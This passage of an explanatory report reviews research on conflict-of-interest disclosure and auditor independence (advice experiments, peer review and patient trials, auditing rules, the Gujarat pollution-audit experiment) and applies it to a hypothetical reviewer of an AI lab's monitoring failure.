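| | Required | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| 3. Choice (248 pairs) | None | 39% | 57 | 30% |
| | Required | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| | Voluntary | 24% | 32 | 52% |

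The first experiment reproduced the coin result with adults from Pittsburgh instead of students. People who read the disclosure trusted their advisers less, but their guesses were further above the true number than those of people who did not read it. In the other two experiments, requiring disclosure roughly halved the share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest, and guesses became more accurate.

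Almost all the benefit of disclosure came from advisers who gave up the conflict. Disclosure did little to make the others more honest. In the second experiment, advisers who took the conflict overstated the number of dots by 52 with disclosure and 99 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the third, they overstated it by about 145 whether or not they had to disclose the conflict.

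Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed only by a conflict they didn't choose. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because advisers who take a conflict they will have to disclose may differ from those who take one they can hide. The result also doesn't fit easily with strategic exaggeration. Advisers who chose their conflict should expect as much discounting as those who didn't, yet they showed no sign of compensating for it.

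Money doesn't fully explain why so many advisers refused the conflict. In the second experiment, those who refused it earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, and 74% of the refusers gave ethical reasons. When disclosure was voluntary, all 65 advisers without a conflict disclosed that they had none. Of the 20 with a conflict, 11 disclosed it, mostly because they thought the other person had a right to know.

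Petra can't undo her four years at the lab, but she can sell her shares or turn down the review, which suggests that the timing of a disclosure rule matters. If the appointing body announces before choosing anyone that it will publish every reviewer's ties, some candidates may sell their shares or decline. If it asks for a disclosure only after Petra has started work, she is closer to the advisers who had no choice about their conflict. However, the advisers who refused a conflict in these experiments stayed on as advisers and still knew the answer, whereas if Petra declines, the review loses what she knows about the monitoring system.

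### Penalties, reputation and professional norms

Estimators in the coin experiment couldn't punish a bad adviser or opt out. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) changed both conditions in an experiment with 101 pairs of students. Investors received 100 points and could stake as many as they liked on guessing a hidden number between 1 and 100. A guess within 10 of the number doubled the stake, and any other guess halved it. Advisers knew that the number was between 26 and 50, so the honest suggestion was 38. They earned a flat fee plus 40% of the number the investor guessed, but only if the investor staked something.

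In some sessions, investors could also commit in advance to paying 10 points to fine the adviser 25 points if the investor lost and the advice was more than 10 away from the number. The fine nearly equaled the 24.8 points an adviser could gain by moving an investor's guess from 38 to 100.

When the conflict was hidden, advice was off by 20 on average, with or without fines. With disclosure alone, the average error was 15, a difference that could have been due to chance. With both disclosure and fines, it was 10, significantly lower than in the other conditions, and investors' own errors fell from about 22 to 14. Only 15% of the investors in that condition committed to the fine, so advisers seem to have responded mainly to the threat of a fine.

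Disclosure may not have backfired here, even without fines, because investors could refuse to stake anything. When no fines were available, 22% of investors who learned of the conflict staked nothing, whereas everyone staked something when the conflict was hidden. Advisers therefore had a reason to look honest. Readers of an incident review can also refuse to believe it, but penalties would be harder to copy. Church and Kuang's advisers were certain to be fined if their advice was bad and the investor had lost after choosing to have fines, because the experimenters knew the right number. After a real failure, an appointing body could fairly penalise a misquoted transcript or an undeclared tie, but it couldn't prove that Petra's overall judgement was too generous.

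The evidence on reputation is mixed. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the finding that disclosure can make advice more biased, but found that the effect shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience and built reputations. They also found that leaving a conflict undisclosed can make it easier for reputations to form. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used jars of coins, and let advisers build reputations that clients used to choose among them. Advisers showed little self-serving bias while their conflicts were hidden, but disclosure led to advice that was biased in a way clients found difficult to detect.

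Both teams found that reputation can restrain advisers who haven't disclosed a conflict, but they disagree about what happens when advisers do disclose one. Deck and Tracy's set-up differs from most AI incident reviews because the clients who received the advice also chose the adviser, so an adviser who wanted more work had to please the people she was informing. If a lab picks its own reviewers, Petra writes for the public but depends on the lab for her next job, so concern for her reputation with the lab could make her more biased.

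Professional norms may also determine whether disclosure helps. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, ran a series of studies with real money at stake and found that disclosing a conflict made advisers more aware of the norms they thought applied. Disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. The perceived norm varied with the setting and between experts and people playing the role.

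This is encouraging for reviewers who belong to a profession with a strong duty to the public. AI incident reviewers don't yet have such a profession, and it isn't obvious who Petra's client is. If she thinks her client is the lab that asked for the review, a reminder to put the client first could make her report less useful to everyone else. Sah also warns against relying on professional pride. In *Deep Professionalism* (2024), an article about doctors, she notes research suggesting that people's strong sense of their own professionalism can contribute to more unethical behaviour.

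### From coin jars to incident reviews

Of these conditions, the option to give up the conflict has the best support, because Sah and Loewenstein found that it helped in two experiments with different groups of people. The evidence for penalties comes from one experiment, with 26 pairs in the condition that combined fines with disclosure. Studies of reputation have produced contradictory results, and professional norms can either reduce or increase bias.

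The students who guessed at the coins are in some ways a good model for the readers of an incident review. They saw the jar briefly from a distance and had to rely on someone who had examined it closely, much as readers rely on a reviewer who has seen the lab's transcripts. The advisers are a weaker model for the reviewer, because they were anonymous and had only a few dollars at stake. Petra would sign her report, and other specialists could criticise it for years. This gives her more reason to be careful, but the lab's goodwill may also be worth far more to her than $5.50.

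The advisers also mostly knew that they were exaggerating. In the house experiment, their private estimates averaged about $203,000 with or without a conflict, while their suggestions rose far above that. But Moore's agents gave biased figures even in private, and a reviewer with friends at the lab is probably more like them. If Petra sincerely believes that the monitoring failure was hard to foresee, she has no guilt that disclosure could relieve, so moral licensing should matter less. She may still exaggerate strategically, stating her honest opinion more strongly because she expects readers to dismiss any praise from a former employee.

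Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the coin experiment and so is partly defending earlier work, but the point is a good one. Estimators in that experiment learned from the disclosure that the adviser's pay depended on how high their estimate was, and participants in the dot experiment learned the adviser's payment scheme, so both groups could tell which way the advice was likely to lean. Readers couldn't tell which way Petra was likely to lean from a line saying that she worked at the lab for four years.

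The advisers in all these experiments worked alone, whereas incident reviewers often work in teams. Cain's thesis cites bargaining experiments in which groups made less generous offers than individuals, and suggests that advisers who see themselves as a group separate from their audience may give more self-interested advice. Cain did not test this with disclosure. If it is true, a team of former colleagues who have all declared their ties could be more biased than any of them would be alone.

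## Experiments on people who read a disclosure

Disclosure could work even if it left reviewers as biased as before, provided readers corrected for the bias by roughly the right amount. In the coin-jar experiment, the people receiving advice corrected too little, although the advisers were also exaggerating more. In other experiments, which focused on the recipients, people who learned of a conflict of interest followed the advice more, trusted the adviser more, changed nothing, or marked down good and bad work alike, depending on the setting.

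### Less trust, more compliance

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, asked people to choose which of two dice to roll, each with its own list of prizes. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. The choosers saw both lists, and a stranger acting as their adviser handed them a written recommendation and watched them choose. Advisers with a conflict of interest got to roll a die only if the chooser took die B. Some of these advisers had to write this on the recommendation form, and others were not allowed to disclose it.

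Most advisers with a conflict recommended die B, whether or not they disclosed it. In the first experiment, choosers who read the disclosure trusted this advice less. They agreed less that the adviser had put choosers' interests first, averaging 2.86 on a five-point scale, against 3.35 for choosers who read no disclosure. Yet 81% of those who read the disclosure took die B, compared with 53% of those who did not. They also felt more eager to help the adviser (3.44 against 3.03) and more uncomfortable about refusing (3.14 against 2.57). The researchers call this a panhandler effect, because the chooser takes the disclosure as a request for a favour.

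Five more experiments varied the setting. The table shows how many choosers took die B after an adviser with a conflict recommended it. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

| Experiment | Setting | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 pairs) | Adviser watches | 53% | 81% |
| 2 (62 pairs) | Larger prizes, up to a $50 voucher | 36% | 82% |
| 3 (72 pairs) | Adviser discloses | – | 84% |
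| | Third party discloses | – | 52% |
| 4 (126 pairs) | Adviser discloses | – | 92% |
| | Third party discloses and adviser knows | – | 72% |
| | Third party discloses and adviser doesn't know | – | 47% |
| 5 (139 pairs) | Adviser watches | 28% | 88% |
| | Same choosers reconsider after adviser leaves | 28% | 50% |
| | Chooser decides in private from the start | 15% | 59% |
| 6 (66 pairs) | Adviser knows about a prize the chooser can't see | 64% | 87% |

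Choosers trusted the advice equally little whether the adviser or a note in their own instructions revealed the conflict, but far fewer followed the advice when the note revealed it. In the fourth experiment, a third-party disclosure helped even if the adviser knew about it, and helped more if the adviser didn't. Of the choosers who had read a disclosure and taken die B in front of the adviser, 43% switched when they had a chance to reconsider after the adviser had gone.

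These changes reduced the pressure but did not eliminate it. Among choosers who decided in private, those who had read a disclosure were still much more likely to take die B, so the adviser's presence can't be the whole explanation. Some of them may have wanted a stranger to get the $5 voucher offered in that experiment. In every experiment that included a group with no disclosure, that group resisted the bad advice better. The experiments therefore support some ways of disclosing a conflict over others, but they don't show that any of them protects people better than no disclosure.

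*Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, identifies a second source of pressure, which is people's worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of bias. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes one of their tests, on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut. A professionally dressed man paid more than 250 passengers $5 each to fill in a short survey, then offered to swap the $5 for a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less.

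### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

People sometimes trust an adviser more after a disclosure. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) ran five experiments and a field study on blogs. In several of the experiments, readers aged 18 to 24 saw a real blogger's post about making a small flat look bigger, which included praise for a flat-hunting website. For some readers, the researchers added a line in large bold type stating that the website had paid the blogger. These readers trusted the blogger more, particularly as an expert, and were more inclined to take her advice and click through to the website. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards.

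The effect shrank when the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. Readers saw the blogger as more biased only when asked to do this, and even then the post was often at least as persuasive as it was without a disclosure. The researchers conclude that a reader who barely notices a disclosure takes the payment as a sign that the blogger knows the subject, and that thinking about the disclosure weakens this impression.

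The field study is weaker evidence because the bloggers chose when to disclose. Of more than 150,000 posts on 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs, only 346 contained a disclosure. Readers' comments on those posts were more positive, but the few bloggers who disclosed may have written better posts or had friendlier readers. The result also doesn't hold for all online reviews, since an online experiment in *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers' Trust and Attitudes* found that disclosing sponsorship lowered trust in a product reviewer.

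Surgeons are a closer parallel to incident reviewers, because their bias comes from their training. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied more than 250 recorded consultations in which men learned that they had localised prostate cancer, which doctors can treat with either surgery or radiation. When the surgeon disclosed a bias towards surgery, 71% of the patients went on to have it, compared with 26% of the others. The team then showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing the surgeon. When the video included the disclosure, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when it did not.

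The nine-point difference in the video experiment is a better estimate of the effect of admitting bias than the 45-point difference in the clinics, where surgeons who admitted their bias may also have argued harder for surgery. Even the nine points may not come from the admission alone, because the actor also claimed expertise by reminding viewers that surgeons know more about surgery than about radiation.

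In an incident review, it would be hard to separate a reviewer's conflict of interest from her expertise. "Petra worked at the lab for four years" discloses a conflict, but it is also her main qualification for the job. A reader who skims it could easily come away trusting her more.

### Doctors, peer reviewers and patients

Professionals might do better, since many are trained to judge evidence. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented trials of invented drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. They randomly varied the quality of each trial, through features such as sample size, blinding and length of follow-up, and also varied what the summary disclosed about funding.

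The doctors had more confidence in trials with stronger methods and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. They had less confidence in industry-funded trials and, according to NEJM Clinician, the most in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. But they marked down industry-funded trials by a similar amount whether the methods were strong or weak, as Kesselheim explained to Medical Xpress (2012). This worried the researchers because they thought a trial's rigour should affect its credibility more than its funding does, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard.

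Two later experiments found no such discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real industry-funded trials. Adding the funding source and the trial authors' conflicts of interest lowered the doctors' confidence in the conclusions by 0.4 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4). The researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a moderate discount remains possible.

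Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists assess a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Those who read that a drug company had funded it rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it at 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10 on average, that a drug company can influence a study's results. They rated a trial's credibility 0.8 points lower when the new drug beat the existing one than when it didn't.

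The results may differ because of what the participants knew. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains. They also read several summaries, so they could see the funding statement change. The French and Dutch doctors read one summary each and did not know what the researchers were testing. Some of the discount in Kesselheim's study may therefore reflect how doctors think they should treat industry funding, which is not always how they treat it when nobody draws their attention to it.

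The best evidence on professionals comes from *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a randomised trial of real peer review at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The trial lasted more than three years and covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. Software emailed the authors' conflict declarations to some of a manuscript's reviewers but not to others, so the researchers could compare scores for the same paper. The trial did not test disclosure of the reviewers' own conflicts, which journals often handle by recusal.

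Reviewers who received the declarations scored the manuscripts at 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who didn't scored them at 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, which includes zero. Editors at the journal had earlier said that a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper, so the trial rules out a drop in scores large enough to do that.

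In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the information remembered seeing it, so most hadn't simply missed it. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they were confident they could correct for them. But when asked what score they would have given with the opposite information, they gave almost the same scores as their real ones.

The reviewers may have been right to leave their scores alone. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict had commercial funding, while 140 had government funding, which gives a reviewer little reason for suspicion. The commercially funded manuscripts also showed no sign of a discount (2.88 with the declarations and 2.85 without), but there were so few of them that the researchers could have missed a discount of about a quarter of a point. The reviewers were also scoring quality, which they could judge from the manuscript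 itself. A commentator in the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2020) suggested that knowing about a conflict may affect how credible readers find a paper without affecting how good they think it is.

Disclosure had just as little effect on patients. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, worked with a US hospital to test disclosure letters on 1,903 patients. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some received a standard appointment letter, and others one that disclosed the payments, in some cases with an explanation of the risks or benefits of such ties. The hospital sent the letters before the appointments, so the disclosure came from a third party and patients had time to think, in line with the advice from the dice experiments.

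Among the 867 patients who completed a survey afterwards, those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's payments. They did not trust the doctor or the hospital any less, and disclosure didn't lead patients to miss or cancel more appointments. Explaining the risks and benefits made no difference either. Of those who remembered the letter, 6% said it had affected their opinion of their doctor. Sah thinks that patients were finding reasons to keep trusting doctors they would have had trouble replacing. They may also have had better evidence about their doctor than the letter gave them, such as years of treatment.

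In an earlier trial, patients who received letters about how medical practices paid their doctors came to trust the doctors more, according to HealthDay's *Financial Disclosure by Physicians Builds Patient Trust*. But only about a third of these patients felt confident that they could judge how the payment arrangements affected their care.

### How much to discount

The other two-thirds had a point. A disclosure usually describes a tie, such as a payment, a job or a friendship. To correct for it, readers need to know how much the tie has changed the findings and in which direction, which the adviser may not know. John and colleagues observe that nobody has agreed on what a peer reviewer should do about a declared conflict. She might recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or consult another expert, and journals don't tell her which to do.

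In an example with invented numbers, Petra's report puts the lab's responsibility for the failure at 50 out of 100, and readers know only that she used to work there. Suppose half of all former employees are loyal and rate their old lab's responsibility 20 points too low, 30% get it right, and 20% are resentful and rate it 20 points too high. The true figure could then be 70, 50 or 30.

If readers accept the 50, their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 16.7 points. Former employees are 6 points too lenient on average, so the best fixed correction is to add 6, but this reduces the typical error only to 15.6. If readers instead assume that every former employee is loyal and add 20, their typical error rises to 21.0, which is worse than if they had ignored the tie.

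More generally, let m be the average leniency of reviewers with a given tie, and v the variance in leniency among them. If readers add a correction c to every report, their average squared error is

v + (m − c)²

With no correction, c is zero and the error is v + m². A correction therefore helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the average bias. Even the ideal correction leaves v, the error from differences between reviewers whose disclosures look the same. In the example, v is 244 of the original 280.

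More detail about the tie can reduce v. If readers learned that Petra left on good terms and could rule out resentment, the best correction would be to add 12.5, and the typical error would fall to 9.7. This assumes that Petra doesn't strategically exaggerate her rating to offset the correction she expects.

Whatever correction readers choose, they apply it to the accurate reviewers too. If Petra is one of the 30% who get it right, adding 20 points turns a correct report into a badly wrong one. Kesselheim's doctors may have done something similar when they marked down rigorous trials. But a uniform discount may be justified. John and colleagues cite evidence that industry-funded trials favour the sponsor more often even after allowing for quality, which would mean that good methods don't remove all the bias. The trials Kesselheim's doctors rated were invented, so there was no true result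 to show whether their discount was too large.

Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, avoided this problem by making sure the advice was good. In six experiments with 1,766 people, disclosing a conflict damaged trust in the adviser even when participants had all the information they needed to see that the advice was sound. Participants seem to have wondered what kind of person gets into such a position. Telling them that the conflict arose from circumstances outside the adviser's control could reduce the damage.

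Disclosure had a second effect when the advice went against the adviser's interest. It showed people that she had given something up, which raised their trust. Whether they trusted her more or less overall depended on which effect was stronger. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, criticism from a friend carries extra weight. A disclosure could still mislead readers if it mentioned Petra's friendship with her flatmate but not that her managers had ignored her warnings. A critical report would then look like a sacrifice when it might be revenge.

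### From patients and peer reviewers to readers of an incident review

None of these experiments involved an incident review, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. The pressure to comply probably affects the general public least. Someone who reads Petra's report at home isn't being watched by her and won't earn her a bonus by agreeing with it. People who deal with her directly are more exposed, such as an official at a private briefing or a specialist who would have to question her good faith in front of mutual friends. An appointing body could reduce the pressure on them by publishing the reviewers' ties itself and by giving officials time to reach their conclusions after the reviewers have left. These steps are easy enough to justify on limited evidence, much of which comes from strangers choosing between chocolate bars and gift cards.

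The tendency to mistake a conflict for a credential seems more likely to carry over to the public and to journalists who don't specialise in AI, since they would see the disclosure as one line in a long technical document, much as the blog readers did. Asking readers to think about a disclosure weakened the effect in the blog experiments, so it would probably help to disclose the tie before the findings and say which findings it could affect. For Petra, that would mean stating at the start that her flatmate worked on the monitoring system and that her judgement is therefore most open to question in the section on monitoring.

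If news coverage focuses on a reviewer's conflict of interest, readers may react more like Kesselheim's doctors, who were focused on funding from the outset and marked down strong and weak trials alike. A journalist with an hour to summarise the report can't easily check its methods, and could easily lead with the conflict in a headline such as "former employee clears lab". The company could also exploit this reaction by pointing to a reviewer's ties when it dislikes her findings.

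A regulator's technical staff are more like the peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They would read the whole report, know about the conflict, believe they had allowed for it, and quite possibly not change their assessment at all. John and colleagues suggest that editors could bring in a methodologist or an extra reviewer for papers with serious conflicts. A regulator could likewise ask someone without ties to the lab to recheck the parts of the report that a reviewer's tie affects most, though the trial didn't test whether this works.

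Readers of a report on an AI incident may also be reluctant to doubt the team that wrote it, as the patients were to doubt their own doctors. Sah links the patients' reluctance to earlier research in which people trusted their main adviser more when a second opinion was costly. After an AI incident, a second opinion may be impossible to get, because the company may have let only one team see the transcripts.

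## How auditing keeps reviewers apart from clients, and how well it works

Financial auditors start from much the same position as Petra, since the company whose accounts they examine hires and pays them. Auditing rules ban many ties, put time limits on others, and require outsiders to inspect the work, rather than relying on readers to correct for a reviewer's ties. Researchers have measured how well several of these rules work, and one team has tested a more radical alternative in a randomised experiment.

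### The rules as a working system

The IESBA code sets out a procedure. An accountant identifies threats to her judgement, asks how serious a reasonable and informed third party would find them, and then removes them, reduces them or turns down the work. Petra could face all five of the code's threats. Her shares raise the threat of self-interest, and any monitoring code she wrote raises that of self-review. IESBA defines the other three by how they operate:

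- Advocacy: she has promoted the client's position so actively that her objectivity suffers. This would apply if she had given talks holding up the lab's monitoring as a model for the industry.
- Familiarity: a close or long relationship makes her less sceptical, as living with a member of the monitoring team might.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters her from acting objectively. The lab could create it by hinting that her nonprofit might lose access to its next model.

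The current handbook dates from October 2025. IESBA's *Now Available* (2025) lists revisions on using the work of outside experts, which take effect in December 2026. Incident reviewers similarly have to rely on someone else's expertise when only one of the lab's own engineers can explain a log.

American rules are more specific. Rule 2-01, part of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, aims to make auditors independent of their clients both in fact and in appearance, and restricts their financial, employment and business relationships. Audit team members, their spouses and their dependants may not own any shares in the client. A team member's parent, sibling or adult child may not hold a job at the client that influences its accounts. A former employee of the client may join the audit firm, but may not help audit any period in which they worked for the client. Much of the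 detail on families and investments dates from the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000), and the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) updated parts of it.

If these rules applied to Petra, she would have to sell her shares. Her old job would not bar her, even though code she wrote might still have been running, because the monitoring failed after she left. The rules name spouses and siblings but not flatmates, so her living arrangements would fall under the general standard, which is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think her capable of impartial judgement.

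Congress added time limits in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years, and SEC rules then keep them off that client's audits for another five. The Act also imposes a one-year cooling-off period. An audit firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The penalty falls on the audit firm, which loses the client if one of its auditors takes such a job there too soon.

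Sarbanes-Oxley also bars audit firms from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. Such work creates a self-review threat, because the firm may end up auditing its own work. A firm that earns more from consulting than from auditing also has a reason not to upset the client. A group that advised an AI lab on its monitoring and later reviewed a monitoring failure would face the same two problems.

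The European Union requires companies to rotate audit firms as well as partners. Under its 2014 audit regulation, a listed company, bank or insurer must normally change audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to public tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms jointly.

Two further rules require checks on the audit work itself. Before a firm signs an opinion, a second partner who did not work on the audit reviews the team's main judgements. This catches some errors with little extra work, but the second partner works for the same firm and shares its interest in keeping the client. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to review selected audits. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

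None of these rules stops the company from paying its own auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the hiring decision from managers to a committee of the board, but the board is still part of the company. In every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited party hired its auditor directly. They worked with a regulator in India to create a market where it did not.

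### The experiment in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory normally hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state pollution board.

The rules for this system already included several safeguards used in financial auditing. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose the right to audit. But factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.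 The pollution board trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned each factory a random auditor, whom it had to accept, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. For these factories, they also sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, they based pay on accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

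Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories that had kept the usual arrangement. The researchers could then compare the readings auditors reported with those the colleges took soon afterwards.

| Share of readings | Usual audits | Back-checks of usual audits | Reformed audits | Back-checks of reformed audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in chimney gas, just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
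| All pollutants, at or below the limit (approximate) | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

The second row adds up the researchers' regression estimates. Under the usual arrangement, auditors passed 29 percentage points more readings than the back-checks did. Under the reformed one, the gap was about 5 points, so false passes fell by roughly 80%. Auditors reported particle readings just inside the limit for most factories, which suggests they cheated by choosing values that would pass without attracting attention. The reform reduced this clustering but did not end it.

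Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed arrangement, so the improvement can't have come simply from better auditors joining the reformed group. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with the back-checks, the difference was in the same direction, but the sample was smaller and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

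About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at factories in the reformed group averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall effect, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

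The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reporting changed what factories did mainly where the board was likely to punish them.

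### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every factory in the reformed group received the whole package of reforms, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. The researchers judged their sample too small to test each reform separately, and expected some to achieve little alone.

A simple model shows why the parts depend on each other. Suppose an auditor gains G from a false report, in fees or future work. A back-check happens with probability q, and an auditor who fails one loses P. If he cares only about money, he will lie when

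G > qP

Random assignment and central payment reduce G, because the factory can't reward the auditor by hiring him again, though it could still offer a bribe. Back-checks raise q, while the accuracy bonus and the risk of losing well-paid work raise P. Because q and P are multiplied, they deter the auditor only if someone checks his work and he loses something when he fails a check. When q is one fifth, as in Gujarat, the loss must be at least five times the gain to deter him.

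There is weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Pollution readings from auditors in the reformed group fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors working under the usual arrangement also reported more accurately if a back-checker had recently visited one of their factories. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time.

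The experiment didn't test random assignment or central payment on its own, so it can't show that either would have worked without the back-checks. Random assignment and central payment are the two parts that would address Jackson and Ford's complaint that OpenAI picked its own investigators.

### Changing the partner

Rotation is supposed to stop an auditor from becoming too close to a client, and to bring in someone who will notice what the previous auditor missed. A law that fixes the date of rotation also helps researchers study its effects, because the company can't choose when to make the change. Researchers still have to judge the quality of an audit indirectly, usually from the accounts the auditor approved.

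Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had a more direct measure for Chinese companies, the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Under mandatory rotation, auditors demanded corrections more often in the outgoing partner's last year and in the incoming partner's first. The increase before the handover suggests that partners are more careful when they expect a successor to look through their files.

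*Mandatory audit partner rotation* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) also found better audits in the three years after a rotation, in a sample of 273 Chinese listed companies. But it found no improvement where a few large audit firms dominated the market, or where legal institutions were more developed. The result for concentrated markets is discouraging for AI, because very few groups can review a serious AI incident.

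Results from the United States are less favourable. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used regulators' data for 2008 to 2014 and found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped. Audit hours rose after a rotation while fees fell, so firms appear to have absorbed the cost of learning about the client. Some firms had the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one before the handover, which smooths the transition but makes the new partner's start less independent.

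CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports one exception in the same data. Companies announced more corrections to published accounts in the first two years after a rotation. This could be because new partners found old mistakes or because the rotation was disruptive.

Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that companies' financial reporting was worse in a new audit partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, particularly at larger clients. At audit firms outside the four largest, reporting stayed worse for at least three years. An AI incident review might take weeks or months, so a reviewer new to the lab's systems would finish while still in this early period.

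### School ties

Personal ties are harder to study than rotation, because nobody records friendships. In *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) used a rough substitute, counting a Chinese auditor as connected if she had attended the same university as the client's executives.

Connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the client was in financial trouble. Their clients' reported profits relied more on discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that the business's circumstances don't readily explain. These clients were also more likely to have to revise their profits down later. Share prices responded less to their profit announcements, so investors seem to have discounted the figures at least a little, whether or not they knew about the school tie.

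CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, which summarises this study and a companion study of ties to the board members who oversee the audit, concludes that the harm from personal connections (*guanxi* in Chinese) outweighed any benefit from better information flow. Connected auditors were less likely to flag a problem in their audit opinions, and the problems they did flag tended to be less serious. The effect of school ties was weaker at large audit firms, which have more reputation to lose, and when the auditor was based far from the client.

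These findings don't prove that the ties caused the lenient audits. A company with something to hide may look for a friendly auditor, in which case its accounts would have been worse than average anyway. The later corrections help show that the favourable opinions were often mistaken, but they don't explain why the auditors gave them. Connected auditors also earned higher fees, which CUHK Business School interprets as a returned favour. But the fees might also be higher because riskier clients take more work.

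In *Do Alumni Relationships between Executive Directors and Auditors Matter for Financial Reporting*, Wang, Chen and Zhang found a similar link between school ties and manipulated earnings in Chinese data from 2009 to 2019. Their fixed-effects model removes the influence of characteristics that don't change over time, but it can't rule out a company choosing a connected auditor in the year it gets into trouble.

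The size of the effect in China is a poor guide to Petra's case. Two people who attended the same university may never have met, so the average school tie must be far weaker than sharing a flat, and the effect could be larger in her case. But CUHK Business School describes China as having weak law enforcement and an economy that depends heavily on personal connections, and both could make auditors there more likely to favour friends.

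### Who pays for a credit rating

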